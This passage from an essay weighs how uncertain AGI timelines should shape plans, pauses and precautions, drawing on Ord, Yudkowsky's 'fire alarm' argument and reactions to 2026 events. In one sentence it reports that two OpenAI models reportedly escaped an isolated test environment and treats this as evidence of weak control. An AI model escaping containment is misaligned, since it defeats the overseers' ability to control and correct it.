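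A late arrival also leaves time for work that takes years to produce results, such as founding a research field or training students. When Ord met Allan Dafoe ten years earlier, he didn't know what Dafoe meant by "AI governance". The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and governments compete for their advice. Ord almost didn't write his book on existential risk, *The Precipice*, because he feared AGI was too close.

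He estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect, from planning it to people reading it. He gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving in that time, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. When someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, he guesses that it remains the best about half the time after accounting for AI.

The same arithmetic works for readers who disagree with Ord's dates. Suppose a slow project is worthless if AI arrives before it is finished, which has probability p, and a quick project is certain to finish in time. The slow project is then the better choice only if it is more than 1/(1 − p) times as valuable. That threshold is 1.25 times with Ord's 20%, twice with a 50% chance of arrival within five years, and five times with 80%. Ord points out that a person's best option is often several times better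 than her second best, so some slow projects are still worth choosing on a short timeline, though most would not be at 80%.

### The case for concentrating on early dates

One reply to Ord accepts his wide range of dates but concludes that most people should still focus on the early ones, because their work can make more difference there. Fewer people are working on the problem now than will be later. If AI comes early, the world will be more like the present and so easier to plan for. An early arrival is also more dangerous, so there is more harm to prevent. Work for an early date usually remains useful if AI comes late, though the reverse tends to be less true.

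The strength of this argument depends on how quickly extra effort loses its value. Suppose early arrival has a 20% chance, and effort aimed at it does twice as much good as effort aimed at late arrival. Multiplying each probability by the relative good done gives early arrival a weight of 0.4 and late arrival 0.8. If each doubling of effort adds the same amount of good, the best plan divides effort in proportion to these weights, with a third for early arrival. If effort aimed at early arrival did four times as much good, it would get half. The person who made this reply gives fully automated AI research a 50% chance within five years. At that probability, early arrival would get two-thirds of the effort even if effort aimed at it did only twice as much good.

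These shares are for everyone's work combined. An individual needs to know where effort is lacking, which is part of what Ord and his critic disagree about. The critic also concedes that work to make a good future better, rather than to prevent a catastrophe, may have more leverage at later dates.

After METR's November report, some people went much further. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, put the median date for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 if nobody slows development. He argued that most non-technical people in AI safety were pursuing plans that would produce results too late. He wanted them to spend the next six to twelve months persuading AI companies or the government of California to slow down or pause, and to lobby in Washington if a much worse incident occurred.

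If Jurkovic is right about the date, this is sensible advice, and Ord's five-year book is a poor use of time for most people. But following the advice would mean many people changing work at once because of a recent estimate, and Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence for that estimate. The risk is small for people who can easily return to their old work, but larger for someone who would have to abandon a half-finished doctorate.

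### Whether the dates matter at all

A campaigner for a pause in AI development thinks the discussion of dates gets too much attention. In her view, the risk has been too high for years, and a good response, such as a pause, makes sense whether AGI is two years away or ten. She has seen people give up projects that would peak in 2029, then spend months looking for something quicker and worse. They forget that a project can do good before its peak, and that AI may arrive later than the median forecast.

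The table above shows when she is right. If a false alarm would do $2 billion of damage, the government should train its staff at any probability above 6%. It needs to know whether the chance is 10% or 40% only to decide whether to replace the computers. A pause is more like replacing the computers, because it could be very expensive if AI turns out to be safe or far away. Her advice to choose plans that don't depend on the date is good, but it applies less well to a pause, her own example.

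One of her critics adds that dates are useful for more than choosing between plans. Forecasts backed by data have persuaded people in government to pay attention to AI when they had many other problems to deal with.

### Waiting for a fire alarm

Waiting can be the best plan for an expensive precaution if a reliable warning comes in time. Suppose the government in the example waits for a clear sign that AI is about to arrive, and has a 50% chance of getting one early enough to act. Waiting to replace the computers is then worth 10% × 50% × $60 billion, or $3 billion, while replacing them now loses $12 billion on average. Waiting to train staff is worth about $2.5 billion, while training them now is worth $4 billion. Waiting would be better for training only if the chance of a timely sign were above 82%.

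Yudkowsky argued in 2017 that no such sign would come, or at least none that people agreed on. He began with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which smoke filled a room where students were completing a questionnaire. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, while a student sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reacted only 10% of the time. People don't want to look frightened when others seem calm, so they watch each other and do nothing.

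A fire alarm is often weaker evidence of a fire than smoke is, but everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. Yudkowsky thought there would be many signs that AGI was coming, but none that would work like an alarm. Each time AI did something impressive, people could say that the task was easier than it had looked, and after each breakthrough they still wouldn't know how many more were needed.

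He also doubted that experts would know when AGI was only a few years away. Progress depends on the people who know most, and everyone else judges by how hard the work seems with their own tools. At one conference, a panel of well-known researchers had been agreeing that AGI was far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, only two of them answered, both hesitantly.

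He suggested a thought experiment to test whether uncertainty is what holds a person back. The person imagines that everyone agrees on the probability of AGI by some year and on what to do at that probability. If acting now would then feel much easier, their reluctance comes from fear of standing out rather than doubt about the date.

The argument is about when to act, and it gives no evidence that AGI is near. If people can never agree on the signs, they will disagree whether AGI is fifty years away or two. The argument also doesn't show that every precaution should begin at once, since some are still too expensive to justify at the current probability.

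### The alarms of 2026

Events in 2026 came closer to a fire alarm than Yudkowsky had expected. In July, after two OpenAI models reportedly escaped from an isolated test environment, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support ways of deliberately slowing development. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that his post had more than 100 million views within days. A nearly identical resignation from OpenAI in 2024 had drawn 6.1 million.

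Politicians from both American parties took up the warning. The newsletter *AI #185* reported that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a ban on superintelligence, and described one person after another finally admitting that they thought AI might kill everyone. *P(doom)* (Ronacher, 2026) noted that Elon Musk and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had all come out in favour of slowing down. If AGI is now close, Yudkowsky was wrong to predict that the heads of major research groups would still be dismissing such fears when it was almost complete.

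He was right that people would disagree about what the signs meant. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, thought Coxon was sincere but considered extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing. He expected human bottlenecks to limit what AI could gain by improving itself. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, called the affair part of an organised media strategy. Other critics suspected the companies of exaggerating the danger to raise their share prices. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replied by citing a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company ties. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad.

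The social pressure also remained. At a talk by a prominent critic of the technology industry, the audience laughed when the blogger Alex Wennerberg asked why people who protest against data centres have so little to do with people who fear extinction. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026), he concluded that very few people outside a small community take the warnings very seriously.

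The size of the September alarm is also weak evidence of how near the danger is. Lichtenberg points out that most Americans had turned against data centres earlier in the year, partly over electricity bills, so Coxon had a far more receptive audience than earlier critics. Lichtenberg also describes "availability cascades", in which a belief seems more plausible simply because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. Yudkowsky similarly predicted that any general panic would have little to do with how close AGI was. The escaped models were still real evidence that companies had trouble controlling their systems.

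Above all, people who hear a fire alarm know to leave the building. Forlini (2026) complained in Fortune that Coxon had left out the most essential point, which was what the public should do. By the end of 2026, people could say they feared AI with much less embarrassment than in 2017. But they had not agreed on when transformative AI would arrive or how to respond, so a government waiting for agreement before it acted would still have been waiting.

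### When early dates prove wrong

People who act on an early date lose credibility when it passes without incident, and others who never named that date may lose credibility too. Yudkowsky once said that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, held this against Yudkowsky's later book on AI, but allowed that a serial doom-monger can still be right. Alarm can also fade without a failed date. In 2023, more than 30,000 people signed an open letter demanding a pause in AI development, but the public then moved on, according to the podcast episode *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*

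Forecasters can limit this damage by giving a range instead of a single year and by saying beforehand what would change their minds. Valentine, a member of the LessWrong forum, proposed in *Consider chilling out in 2028* (2025) that people seriously reconsider their focus on doom if the situation in 2028 feels basically as it did in June 2025. Valentine compared this to a stop-loss order, an instruction to sell a share automatically if its price falls too far. The idea is good, but "feels basically as it did" is too vague to bind anyone, as Valentine admitted. A measurable condition would be better, such as AI still needing people to choose its research problems.

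Neglected long-term work is harder to notice, because nobody sees the books that people didn't write or the students they didn't train. If Ord had acted on his fear that AGI was close, he wouldn't have written *The Precipice*. He reports meeting many people who work on the largest risks because they read it.

Rushed policy could cost far more. A comment on *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* argues that even a democratically chosen pause might do serious harm if the AI it stopped would never have become dangerous and would have helped economic growth and medical research. Suppose AI would add 0.5% to the output of a $30 trillion economy. A pause that delays this by a year costs $150 billion, whether or not the danger is real. If there is a 10% chance that it is real, the pause is worthwhile only if it would prevent more than $1.5 trillion of harm in that case. The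 harm from a global catastrophe would easily exceed that, so supporters and opponents of a pause disagree mainly about how likely a catastrophe is and whether a pause would prevent it.

A government that can't settle this can pay for better warning instead. Jurkovic wants independent experts to measure AI progress, the share of AI research done by machines, and how companies divide their computing power. He sees this as groundwork for a pause, but the measurements would be just as useful for showing that a pause was unnecessary. In the earlier example, raising the chance of a timely warning from 50% to 80% increases the value of waiting to replace the computers from $3 billion to $4.8 billion, so the government should be willing to pay up to $1.8 billion for the measurements. It should also decide beforehand which results would make it act, because Yudkowsky's argument suggests that people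 will dispute what the results mean as soon as they appear.
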